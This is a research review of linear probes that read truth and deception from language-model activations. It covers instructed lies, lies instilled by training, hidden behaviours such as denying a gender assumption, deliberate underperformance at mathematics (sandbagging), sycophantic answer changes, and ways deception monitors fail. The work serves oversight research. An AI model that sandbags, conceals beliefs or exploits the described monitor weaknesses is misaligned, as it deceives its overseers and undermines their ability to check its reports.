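When a model writes its own reply, the last token may come long after the part that matters. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* gives the example of a reply that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and goes on to describe the city. The researchers call "Hartford" the exact answer, meaning the tokens that would make the reply right or wrong if someone changed them. They had a language model find these tokens, then trained a separate probe at each of several positions, choosing the best layer for each. The AUROCs for Mistral-7b-instruct and Llama-3-8b-instruct included:

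| Token read | Trivia, Mistral | Trivia, Llama | Mathematics, Mistral | Mathematics, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Reading the exact answer instead of the last token raised the AUROC by 0.13 to 0.18 in mathematics, but by only 0.02 for Llama's trivia answers. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* builds on this result and mainly reads exact tokens in both the answer and the question.

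The finding is less of a problem for single-sentence probes than it seems, because the token right after the exact answer worked about as well as the answer's last token. In "The city of Paris is in France." that token is the full stop, so short templates already put the probe close to the best position.

At the end of the question, the model hasn't written anything yet, so a probe can only predict whether the model will answer correctly. The signal was strong at that point, weakened as the reply went on, peaked at the exact answer and rose again near the end. Two probes at different tokens can therefore both predict correctness, one from the difficulty of the question and the other from the answer itself. We might then expect their directions to differ, but these scores can't confirm it because they measure how well a probe predicts correctness at each token, not which direction it uses.

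### A label for every token

Heimersheim's *Try training token-level probes* describes a short experiment with a different aim, finding the words that make a reply false. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London." A second model marked the false words, which gave usable labels for about 100 questions. The probes read activations after layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

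Heimersheim trained probes in four ways. Probes on the last token and on the average of all tokens were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A third probe, trained on every token separately with the label of the whole answer, did badly. This makes sense because "Located on the Seine River" begins both the right and the wrong answer, so identical activations get opposite labels.

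The fourth probe was trained on the word-by-word labels. On held-out answers, it mostly gave high scores only to the false words, though it made mistakes, often on names that span several tokens. When Heimersheim applied the last-token probe to every token, its scores were spread across the text. The fourth probe also classified whole answers better than the averaging probe did, even though it was trained on only 114 statements and the averaging probe on more than 600. However, the two probes had different test sets.

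These results suggest that a model can carry a readable signal of falsehood in the middle of a text, but the word-level probe detects a different property from a truth probe. When a sentence continues after "London", the statement remains false, yet the later words are labelled neutral. The probe therefore detects whether the current word is an error. This resembles the mismatch signal that Ravfogel and colleagues found at the attribute in their tiny models, and we have no reason to expect it to lie along the direction that a full-stop probe learns. The evidence is also weak, because Heimersheim used the test set to choose the penalty on large weights and the probe worked only partly on statements in another format.

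In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad go further by giving the classifier a "bag" of token activations instead of a single token's activation. Poulis and colleagues point out that this classifier also has more than two classes, instead of the usual true and false. If it outperforms an ordinary last-token probe, either change could be responsible.

### Other tokens for steering

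Li and colleagues' steering method, inference-time intervention, learned its directions from the last token of a finished answer but applied them while the model was still generating one. Two follow-up studies tried to fix this mismatch by learning directions from other tokens.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues used Random Peek to narrow the gap between recognizing truth and generating it. They cut each answer off at a random point and saved the last remaining token's activation in every attention head. They then used these activations to choose which heads to steer and in which direction.

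In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) averaged activations over the last few tokens of each answer. They also replaced the linear probe that selects the heads with a small nonlinear network. They got the best results by averaging over four tokens to select the heads and six to compute the directions.

Both papers include comparisons on TruthfulQA that isolate the change of tokens from the method's other main change:

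| Method and measure | No steering | Last token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Peek: truthful answers | 30.6% | 45.4% | 77.2% |
| Random Peek: truthful and informative answers | 29.6% | 42.1% | 63.2% |
| Random Peek: multiple choice | 25.6% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Averaging, linear probe: multiple choice | 33.5% | 36.4% | 43.0% |
| Averaging, nonlinear probe: multiple choice | 33.5% | 40.8% | 50.2% |

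The 32-point gain in truthful answers overstates the improvement, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and many of the corrected answers that Chen and colleagues print for a related model are just that reply. The gain falls to 21 points when answers must also be informative, and it is only 2 points on multiple-choice questions.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from better directions. Changing which tokens the probes read also changes which heads the method steers, and only 40% of the 48 most accurate heads under Random Peek were also in the top 48 for the last token. Hoscilowicz and colleagues report that extra tokens helped particularly in the probing step, which selects the heads, so much of the benefit may come from choosing better heads to steer.

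Both papers also measure the side effects of steering by how much it shifts the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. For Random Peek, the divergence rose from 0.28 to 0.36 at the same nominal strength. For the nonlinear probe, it was 1.40 with the last token and 0.43 with the average, so the last-token version disturbed the model much more and still performed worse.

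On other datasets, the results are mixed. The full method of Chen and colleagues raised multiple-choice accuracy on Natural Questions only from 43.9% to 44.3%. Hoscilowicz and colleagues had more success:

| Test set | No steering | Original intervention | Averaging and nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 41.2% | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 38.5% | 38.6% | 40.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 27.3% | 30.5% | 33.9% |

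These runs combined the extra tokens with the nonlinear probe, however, so they don't show that the tokens were responsible.

### A colon instead of a full stop

Poulis and colleagues compared plain sentences, which end with a full stop, with an instructed prompt that ends with a colon: "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:". The two gave very different probe directions, possibly because the final punctuation token differed.

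To check whether the token's identity matters, researchers replaced the colon after "Answer" with a full stop and trained new probes. The new directions were very similar to the old ones, especially in the later layers where truth becomes readable. The token's identity therefore matters little, at least for these two punctuation marks.

A second control suggests that the position of the token the probe reads matters a lot. Poulis and colleagues kept the question but deleted "Answer:", so the probe read the full stop at the end of the statement. The resulting direction was close to the one from plain sentences. They conclude that the instruction alone doesn't cause the change they observed.

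Deleting "Answer:" can't affect the activation at the statement's full stop, because an activation depends only on the current token and those before it. This control therefore compares two positions in the same text, only a couple of tokens apart. For simple facts, the direction learned after "Answer" was almost perpendicular to the plain-sentence direction in some layers. If the direction at the statement's full stop has a cosine of 0.9 with the plain-sentence direction, for example, its cosine with any direction perpendicular to the plain-sentence direction can be at most 0.44.

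Poulis and colleagues also replaced the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." and kept "Answer:" at the end. The resulting direction again had a low cosine with the plain-sentence direction in most layers, though not as low as with a real instruction. Some of the change therefore seems to come from reading a later token, and some from the instruction.

Still, the token after "Answer" differs from the full stop in more than position, because the model is about to give its verdict there. The activation may therefore represent the next word, like the activations at the end of Marks and Tegmark's prompt. The direction could change a lot between these two tokens but less between, say, the full stops of two consecutive sentences.

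### Pooling all the tokens

Sadeghi and Becker compared the last token with two ways of combining all the tokens in an answer. Max pooling scores every token and keeps the highest score. Mean pooling averages the activations first and then scores the average. The AUROCs on held-out TruthfulQA answers were:

| Model | Last token | Mean pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.906 |
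| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | 0.950 | 0.865 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.868 |

Max pooling did poorly when Sadeghi and Becker applied a direction learned at the last token to all the others. As they note, this shows that the direction doesn't carry over to other tokens, and a direction trained on all of them might do better. The result therefore fits the idea of token-specific signals at least as well as the idea that the last token is simply the best one to read.

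Max pooling has other disadvantages unrelated to the direction. It scores an answer by the token that looks most true, so an answer with one wrong word may still score high because of its other tokens. It also favours long answers. If token scores were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest of 10 would average 1.54 and the highest of 20 would average 1.87.

Mean pooling is a fairer comparison because Sadeghi and Becker recomputed the direction from the averaged activations. Mean pooling lowered the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016, and for Qwen the difference was within the margin of error. A probe therefore performs about equally well on new questions from the same benchmark whether it reads the last token or the average.

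Ying and colleagues tested which tokens give the best transfer between their five types of truth. They trained probes on the last token, on the average of all tokens, and on every token separately, using three kinds of linear probe for each option. Logistic regression on the average transferred best. They show the scores only in a plot, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

Together, the two studies found that averaging slightly lowers accuracy on familiar data and improves transfer, as the model of shared and token-specific signals predicts. But the comparison by Ying and colleagues favours averaging in two ways. They tested every probe on averaged activations, so last-token probes were tested on a new domain and an unfamiliar kind of activation at the same time. They had also narrowed the choice to five layers using probes trained on averages, and a last-token probe might have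 worked better at a different layer.

### Does the choice of token explain poor transfer?

None of the studies discussed here changes only the token position and then tests how well each probe transfers to other datasets at the position it was trained on. Ying and colleagues come closest. The transfer tests in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* used only the best token for each test dataset, and the probes still transferred poorly, so a well-chosen token isn't enough to make a probe general. We can't tell from these tests whether probes on the last token would have transferred worse.

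This gap limits the case against training at a single token. A direction can change greatly within a few tokens, which is a good reason not to apply a full-stop probe to every word of a reply. But this doesn't show that single-token training causes the failures on negation, counting or longer equations. Poulis and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the final full stop, so a change of token can't explain why those probes failed.

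## Statements in context and lies told by models

Most truth probes train on sentences for which three properties coincide. "The city of Paris is in France." is true, the model almost certainly believes it, and it is what the situation calls for, since nothing in the surrounding text asks for a falsehood. A probe that separates such sentences from false ones could be tracking any of these properties. Context and lying pull them apart:

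| Statement by the model | True? | Believed by the model? | What the situation calls for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known fact, with no instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An honest mistake | No | Yes | No |
| A lie told on instruction | No | No | Yes |
| A correct answer despite an instruction to lie | Yes | Yes | No |

In practice, researchers usually take a model to believe an answer if it gives that answer under a neutral prompt.

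### Sentences before the statement

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how a probe's verdict on one statement depends on the statements before it. They used school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight. Each prompt gave the question, then some premises ("The statement 'New York is located in the northern hemisphere' is correct"), then a candidate answer that the prompt called correct or incorrect. The probes read the activation at that last word. Some probes trained on prompts without premises and others on prompts with them. For logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B, the average probabilities that the candidate answer was right were:

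| Premises before the answer | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Support the answer | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Support the answer, but the prompt calls them incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Contradict the answer | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Contradict the answer, but the prompt calls them incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Even the probe trained without premises shifted its scores in the right direction when a premise was relevant. In the rows with rejected premises, the scores lie between those expected if the model relied on its own knowledge and those expected if it accepted what the prompt said. In the first case it would ignore the word "incorrect", because New York is in fact in the northern hemisphere, and in the second it would stop treating the premise as support.

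Irrelevant premises also shifted the probes' scores. Schouten and colleagues replaced the real premises with unrelated ones or with random characters, and divided the size of the resulting shift by that from the real premises. For the probe trained without premises, the ratio was 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 for random characters. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52. The ratios measure only the size of the shift, so they don't show that random characters support an answer as reliably as evidence does. But random characters give no reason to change a verdict in either direction, whether the probe tracks truth or belief.

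A second dataset consisted of captions for pictures that the model could not see, so the premise was its only evidence. For statements that followed from the premise, the probe trained without premises gave an average score of 0.67 when the premise was labeled correct in the prompt and 0.71 when the same premise was labeled incorrect. The probe apparently responded more to what the premise was about than to whether it was labeled correct.

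Choosing another layer doesn't solve the problem, because premises seemed to affect the probe at every layer where it was accurate. An intervention in Llama-2-13B suggests why. The researchers shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along the probe direction, then used the same direction to score the following answer. Answers supported by the premises became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and answers contradicted by them became more probable. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction to draw inferences from one statement to another, so a statement's score partly depends on the statements around it.

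### Text after the statement

Many lies occur in the middle of a conversation. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false sentences into short conversations that end with the assistant stating the sentence. They also made longer versions that continue with unrelated small talk. The replies were written in advance, and the researchers call any falsehood a lie, so the experiment tests context, not intent. They used two models with 8 billion parameters, probed the last token of the conversation, and always tested on a topic left out of training.

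Probes trained on isolated sentences worked well on the short conversations and very poorly on the longer ones. Training on short conversations didn't help, and neither did the method from *Truth is Universal*. The training sets had fewer examples than the activations had dimensions, so the researchers also trained probes on only the 100 strongest components of the activations. The scores rose slightly, but the probes still did much worse on the longer conversations than on the short ones.

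Later text can't change earlier activations, so a probe that reads the lie's last token gives a conversation the same score with or without the small talk that follows it. The failure therefore comes from reading a later token, where the model may not retain information about an earlier claim. Because the location of a lie isn't known in advance, a monitor would have to score every token, including many unlike those in its training set.

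Ichmoukhamedov and Martens instead ended every conversation, in training and testing, with the same instruction to consider whether the conversation contains a lie. This greatly improved transfer from short to longer conversations but slightly worsened transfer among the short formats. A control instruction to count letters also helped, but less. Part of the benefit thus comes from having the same final words every time, and part from prompting the model to consider lies.

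Like Marks and Tegmark, they subtracted each dataset's average activation, in their case for each format and topic. They acknowledge that the probes therefore can't be used directly on a single conversation.

### Asking the model for a verdict

Poulis and colleagues asked models to judge whether a statement was correct. The direction their probes learned from facts after "Is the following correct?" was nearly perpendicular to the one learned from plain sentences. Probes trained on plain sentences were also less accurate on prompts that included the question. Scores dropped sharply at certain layers for single and negated facts, and were much lower across layers for the longer counting tasks. The drop was smaller for arithmetic probes.

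Including an instruction mattered much more than how it was worded. One version asked whether the statement was "TRUE or FALSE", and another asked whether the model could evaluate it. Probes trained with different instructions learned very similar directions. This makes it less likely that they were only detecting one particular next word, though the model may represent "True" and "Yes" in similar ways.

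The instructions also improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, they raised the average AUROC on the three simple fact tasks from 0.96 to 1.0 for a probe trained on one-operation equations. A probe trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly to those tasks without instructions but reached 0.96 with them. The exception was the probe trained on three-operation equations preceded by "Is the following correct?", which had an AUROC of only 0.59 even on new three-operation equations.

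A plausible explanation is that the question makes the model compute a verdict, which it represents in much the same way for arithmetic and geography. In that case, the shared direction might represent "the answer is yes" rather than "this statement is true". Asking "Is the following incorrect?" would distinguish these possibilities, because the correct answer for a true statement would be "no". Poulis and colleagues did not use such a question, so the better transfer is good evidence for a shared verdict but weaker evidence for a shared representation of truth.

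### Probes for lies told on instruction

Besides the truth value of a sentence, a model that lies may represent the right answer, the false answer it is giving, and the instruction or goal that makes it lie. Deception probes try to detect this state, and they give high scores to lies rather than to true statements.

The best-known method comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, rebuild it in *Did you lie?*. They combine instructions to be honest or deceptive with Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, leaving off the last five words of each, and train a linear probe on the last five tokens that remain. To judge a reply, they average the probe's scores over all its tokens. The missing words usually include the ones that would make the sentence true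 or false, so the training labels reflect what the instruction asks for, not whether a statement is true.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies in role-play scenarios when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms on ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across replies, but the described method uses the average score of each reply. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies, and its AUROC was unchanged.

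In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked Gemma 3 models factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, and trained probes on the last token of the reply. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. But in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had given the right answer despite the instruction to lie. A probe for truth or belief should classify these replies as honest. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe did about equally well whether the model had lied (AUROC 1.000) or not (0.998), so it seems to have detected the instruction to lie, or possibly an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out.

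These probes performed poorly when the models changed style. Kumar told the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet. The average AUROC was 0.65 for the smallest model, 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.61 for the next larger one and 0.49 for the largest. He argues that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so remove the surface cues the probes relied on. When he added four of the styles to the training data, the AUROC for the largest model on the other four was 0.983, and he concluded that the probes' fragility came entirely from narrow training data.

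The results support a weaker conclusion. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 the probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Varied training added 0.06, while most of the improvement came with the change of layer. Kumar did not test varied training at layer 27, so we don't know whether it can make up for a poor choice of layer.

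Kumar also concludes that no single direction can represent deception, partly because a probe restricted to the direction with the most variance in the activations had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This doesn't follow, because a full linear probe also scores each reply along a single direction, and his reached 0.998 or more. The test shows only that the direction with the most variance isn't the one that best separates the groups. His transfer results are better evidence for his conclusion.

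### From one kind of deception to another

In the largest model, Kumar's probe for instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on replies that contradicted a belief the model had expressed elsewhere, which means it usually scored them as less deceptive than honest replies. The same test gave 0.753 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Kumar attributes the transfer failures to geometry because retraining the probes at the best layer for the new kind of deception slightly lowered the average AUROC in both models he checked. However, he reports an average of 0.60 for the largest model before retraining, while the six transfer scores it should summarize average 0.42, so his estimate of the layer's role is uncertain.

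Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether a failed probe lacks the necessary information or uses the wrong part of it. They trained a probe on role-play lies in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They then reduced the activations to the 100 strongest components of the role-play data. A search added components one at a time, keeping whichever most improved a probe trained on role-play:

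| Test set | All of the activation | Components chosen with test-domain labels | Components chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

On the third test set the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

The search needed only 8 to 15 components on average. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that works well on the other lies, but ordinary training didn't find it. Confounds in single-sentence datasets have a similar effect. Yoo and Skapars scored the search on examples it hadn't used, so the gain isn't simply overfitting. Still, choosing components by how well they work on sandbagging is a way of training on sandbagging, and nobody would have the labels this requires for a new kind of lie.

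The method in the last column avoids this. For each component, a language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values and judged whether the contrast looked general or specific to the scenarios. This recovered 78% of the possible gain on insider trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. Ranking components by their weight in the original probe didn't help, so a probe's weights are a poor guide to which of its features will transfer.

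Better training data is the more common remedy. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the pair of instructions used in training matters, and that probes can fail even in simple cases by flagging honest replies. They recommend choosing the pair to suit a particular kind of deception. When Cooney and colleagues trained on the more varied data from that study, median accuracy on their own set of lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81, but results differed by model. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. Researchers at Anthropic also found limited transfer with fine-tuned lie detectors, which had an AUROC of 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training and about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out.

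Probes trained on a much larger dataset have had more success. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, labelled by whether the model knowingly stated a falsehood. About three-quarters of the transcripts are artificial, made by adding a follow-up question to examples from existing datasets. According to *SynthDeception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, these probes can outperform leading language models as monitors of deception and sabotage in simulated agent tasks, when the language models see only the agent's actions. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, because an agent's sabotage is very different from such artificial data. But a probe can do this by combining many specific signals, so the result doesn't show that a single direction covers them all.

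### Agreeing with the user

Ying and colleagues built two datasets of lies on which probes for their five types of truth failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model first answered multiple-choice science and mathematics questions without context. Then a user who claimed expertise ("I have a PhD in Mathematics from Berkeley") asked the same questions and proposed an answer. A reply counted as a sycophantic lie if the model replaced its original answer with the user's. The controls were replies in which the model kept its original answer.

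This design measures whether the answer changes, not just whether the model agrees, so it separates dishonesty from ignorance better than earlier tests did. But a changed answer isn't necessarily a lie. A model may revise its belief after reading a mathematician's opinion, since that opinion is evidence about a mathematics question. A probe that tracked belief perfectly would then give both replies high scores, and its AUROC would be close to 0.5. A probe trained on this dataset separates the two replies well, so the model represents some difference between them, but that difference could be between keeping an answer and abandoning one.

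In the other dataset, the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" comes before true and false sentences from Azaria and Mitchell. The situation calls for falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count the true sentences as lies. With these labels, a probe for truth would have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for what the situation calls for would have one near 1. A score near 0.5 fits neither, so the direction learned from ordinary facts seems to lose most of its connection to both truth and what the situation calls for when the model is playing a dishonest person.

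The opposite test shows that some of the connection remains. A probe trained on the dishonest-person sentences had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary facts, which would be 0.72 with its sign reversed. It had learned to give falsehoods high scores and still did so where falsehoods were no longer expected. By contrast, according to Ying and colleagues, the probes in Long and colleagues' *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) followed the instructed output rather than the facts.

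### What chat training changes

Chat models begin as base models, which learn only to predict text, and then receive further training to be useful assistants. Ying and colleagues compared the two stages by training probes on four of their types of truth, leaving out ethics, and testing them on sycophantic lies:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

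Chat training removed at least half of the probes' advantage over guessing. The directions for sycophancy and factual truth also became less similar, and Qwen models showed the same pattern. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other.

Schouten and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model. In the later layers, the probe's outputs for the tuned version depended much more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. The tuned model seems more inclined to treat what it reads as true, even when it would otherwise judge it false. If a chat model treats a user's proposed answer the same way, repeating that answer would look true to a probe that detects belief. Some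 of the missed "lies" in the sycophancy data would then be real changes in the model's belief, which no honesty probe should flag. Nobody has tested this explanation on that data.

### Models trained to lie

Safety researchers worry most about lies from a model that acquired a hidden goal in training and conceals it without being told to. Cooney and colleagues compared lies told on instruction with lies instilled by training. To study lies told on instruction, they tested 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, on trivia questions that each model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They used 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. The detectors generally did better on more capable models.

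For the second kind, the researchers made 13 models with hidden behaviours. Some, for example, assume the user is a woman and use feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Others deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English. The researchers first produced these behaviours with a detailed system prompt, then trained the model on the resulting replies without the prompt. All 13 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers kept only conversations in which this reasoning showed the hidden belief.

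One of their detectors was the rebuilt probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Another, the Did-You-Lie probe, asks the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activation at its yes or no. Its training conversations, which are about the countries of famous cities, include models that lie and confess and models that lie and then deny it, so the probe can't succeed just by reading the answer. A third detector uses the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, is 0.5 for guessing. The median scores were:

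| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Much of the first probe's drop in performance comes from its threshold. Its balanced accuracy on trained lies was close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's. The direction still ranked many lies above honest replies, though far less reliably than before.

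Training also doesn't always cause the drop. The two sets of lies differ in subject, since one is about trivia and the other is about the model's own behaviour or knowledge. To separate the effect of subject from that of training, Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained model the system prompt about the user's gender. The first probe did just as badly on this model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so its failure on this kind of lie didn't depend on training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training caused its drop. They ran this check for only one of the hidden behaviours.

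A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, the comparison favours it because the researchers selected conversations in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

They needed that selection because a model trained to state a falsehood may come to believe it or repeat it without representing it as false. They examined seven earlier families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. For their own models, they tested whether the hidden belief affected behaviour outside the training data. The models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of new cases for one base model and 78% for the other. The models that underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

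To test a probe on a model's lies, a researcher has to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. That requires some other way of revealing the belief, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that the tests are therefore restricted to lies that someone can expose in at least one setting. A probe may be less accurate on lies that nobody can yet expose.

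## What evidence would show that a direction generalises

One high transfer score can't show that a direction is universal, because most of the errors described so far can produce one. A claim of generality should pass several tests that rule out different errors:

| Test | Error it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only floor | The wording alone gives away the label | Features that only a language model can compute, such as plausibility |
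| Random-label control | The probe could have fitted almost any labels | Features that really do track truth in the training set |
| Held-out domains | The researcher tuned the probe to the domain it is supposed to predict | Domains that nobody tested |
| Data that separate truth from related features | The probe detects polarity, likelihood or common belief | Related features that nobody thought of |
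| Comparison of directions | Two vectors look different but rank sentences alike | Whether both directions track the same confound |
| Intervention | The model doesn't use what the probe reads | What the direction represents |

### What the words alone predict

Headroom is the gap between the floor that simple features of the text can reach and the ceiling that the full input allows. Garg measures how much of that gap a probe covers:

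$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

$U$ is 0 for a probe at the floor and 1 for a probe at the ceiling. To re-examine Marks and Tegmark's published accuracies, Garg trained classifiers on the words and short letter sequences in the same sentences. Nobody can estimate the ceiling from those sentences alone, because judging whether they are true takes knowledge of the world. Garg therefore sets the ceiling to an accuracy of 1, which can only lower a positive $U$.

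On most of the datasets, the words alone predicted truth little better than guessing. But they gave an accuracy of 0.99 on "larger than" sentences and 0.97 on "smaller than" sentences, so a probe trained and tested on either set shows almost nothing about the model. Transfer between datasets is more informative:

| Trained on | Tested on | Words alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
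| Both size comparisons | Spanish-English translation | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translation | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row the headroom is 0.51 and the probes beat the floor by 0.48, so $U$ is 0.94. High accuracy isn't always such strong evidence. Garg also examined published probes that predicted a user's age from a conversation with 0.98 accuracy, and found that the words of the conversation alone gave the same accuracy.

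The floor is 0.00 in the last row because the link between number size and truth reverses between the two sets, so a classifier that learns it from one set gets every statement in the other wrong. The 13B model's probe also got nearly all of them wrong, so it had probably learned something about number size. The 70B model's probe did not show this reversal, but it did little better than guessing.

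Headroom is not meaningful for that row. With a floor of 0.00, the formula gives the 70B model's probe a $U$ of 0.55 even though the probe performs close to chance, so Garg compares such scores directly with the floor and with chance. Kumar acknowledges a similar problem with deception probes. In his two largest models, the text-only classifier scored below 0.5, which inflated the probes' apparent advantage over it.

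A low floor shows only that one set of text features fails to predict truth. A classifier that counts words can't measure how plausible a sentence is, so a probe that detects plausibility rather than truth could also score far above this floor. Researchers should therefore compute a second floor from the probability that the model assigns to the text.

### Could the probe have learned random labels?

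A flexible probe with enough training data may learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control:

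| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear one could have done almost as well on meaningless labels. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

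For truth probes, shuffling the labels of individual sentences is a weak control. No classifier could predict the shuffled labels of new sentences, so every probe would score about 0.5 on them. A stronger control would give each country a random label and then test the probe on new cities. For example, every sentence ending in "China" might count as true and every sentence ending in "France" as false. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to controls of this kind because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in the control, so the task rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble natural language.

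A more targeted control shuffles labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. When labels are shuffled among activations at the same position, position still predicts success, but nothing else in the activation does. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. Truth researchers could similarly shuffle labels within groups of equally plausible sentences.

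These controls can expose only the confounds that the researcher builds into them. A probe that detects plausibility rather than truth could still be highly selective, because plausibility is a real property of the text and not an arbitrary label.

### Domains that played no part in the choices

To test generality, a researcher has to hold out whole domains, such as a topic, a sentence form or a task, instead of individual sentences, and make every choice without them:

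1. Divide the domains into three groups, for training, validation and testing.
2. Train the probe on the first group. Use only the first two groups to choose the layer, the token, the penalty on large weights, the sign of the direction and the threshold.
3. Freeze all of these and score the test domains once.

Validation data of the same kind as the training data aren't enough for choosing the layer. Von Klinski and colleagues use the earliest layer at which the validation AUROC reaches its maximum, as the designers of some of their probes did. On the city sentences of Poulis and colleagues, this rule could select a layer from 4 to 10, where the probe is nearly perfect on new affirmative sentences but ranks negated ones backwards.

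Tuning on the test domain causes the opposite problem, because it can make a useless probe look useful. Suppose a probe can't distinguish true from false sentences in a new domain, and a researcher tests it on 50 of each. Its AUROC will vary around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the researcher tries 32 layers, keeps the score furthest from 0.5 and flips the probe's sign if that score is below 0.5, the reported AUROC will typically be about 0.63, assuming the layers vary independently. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller.

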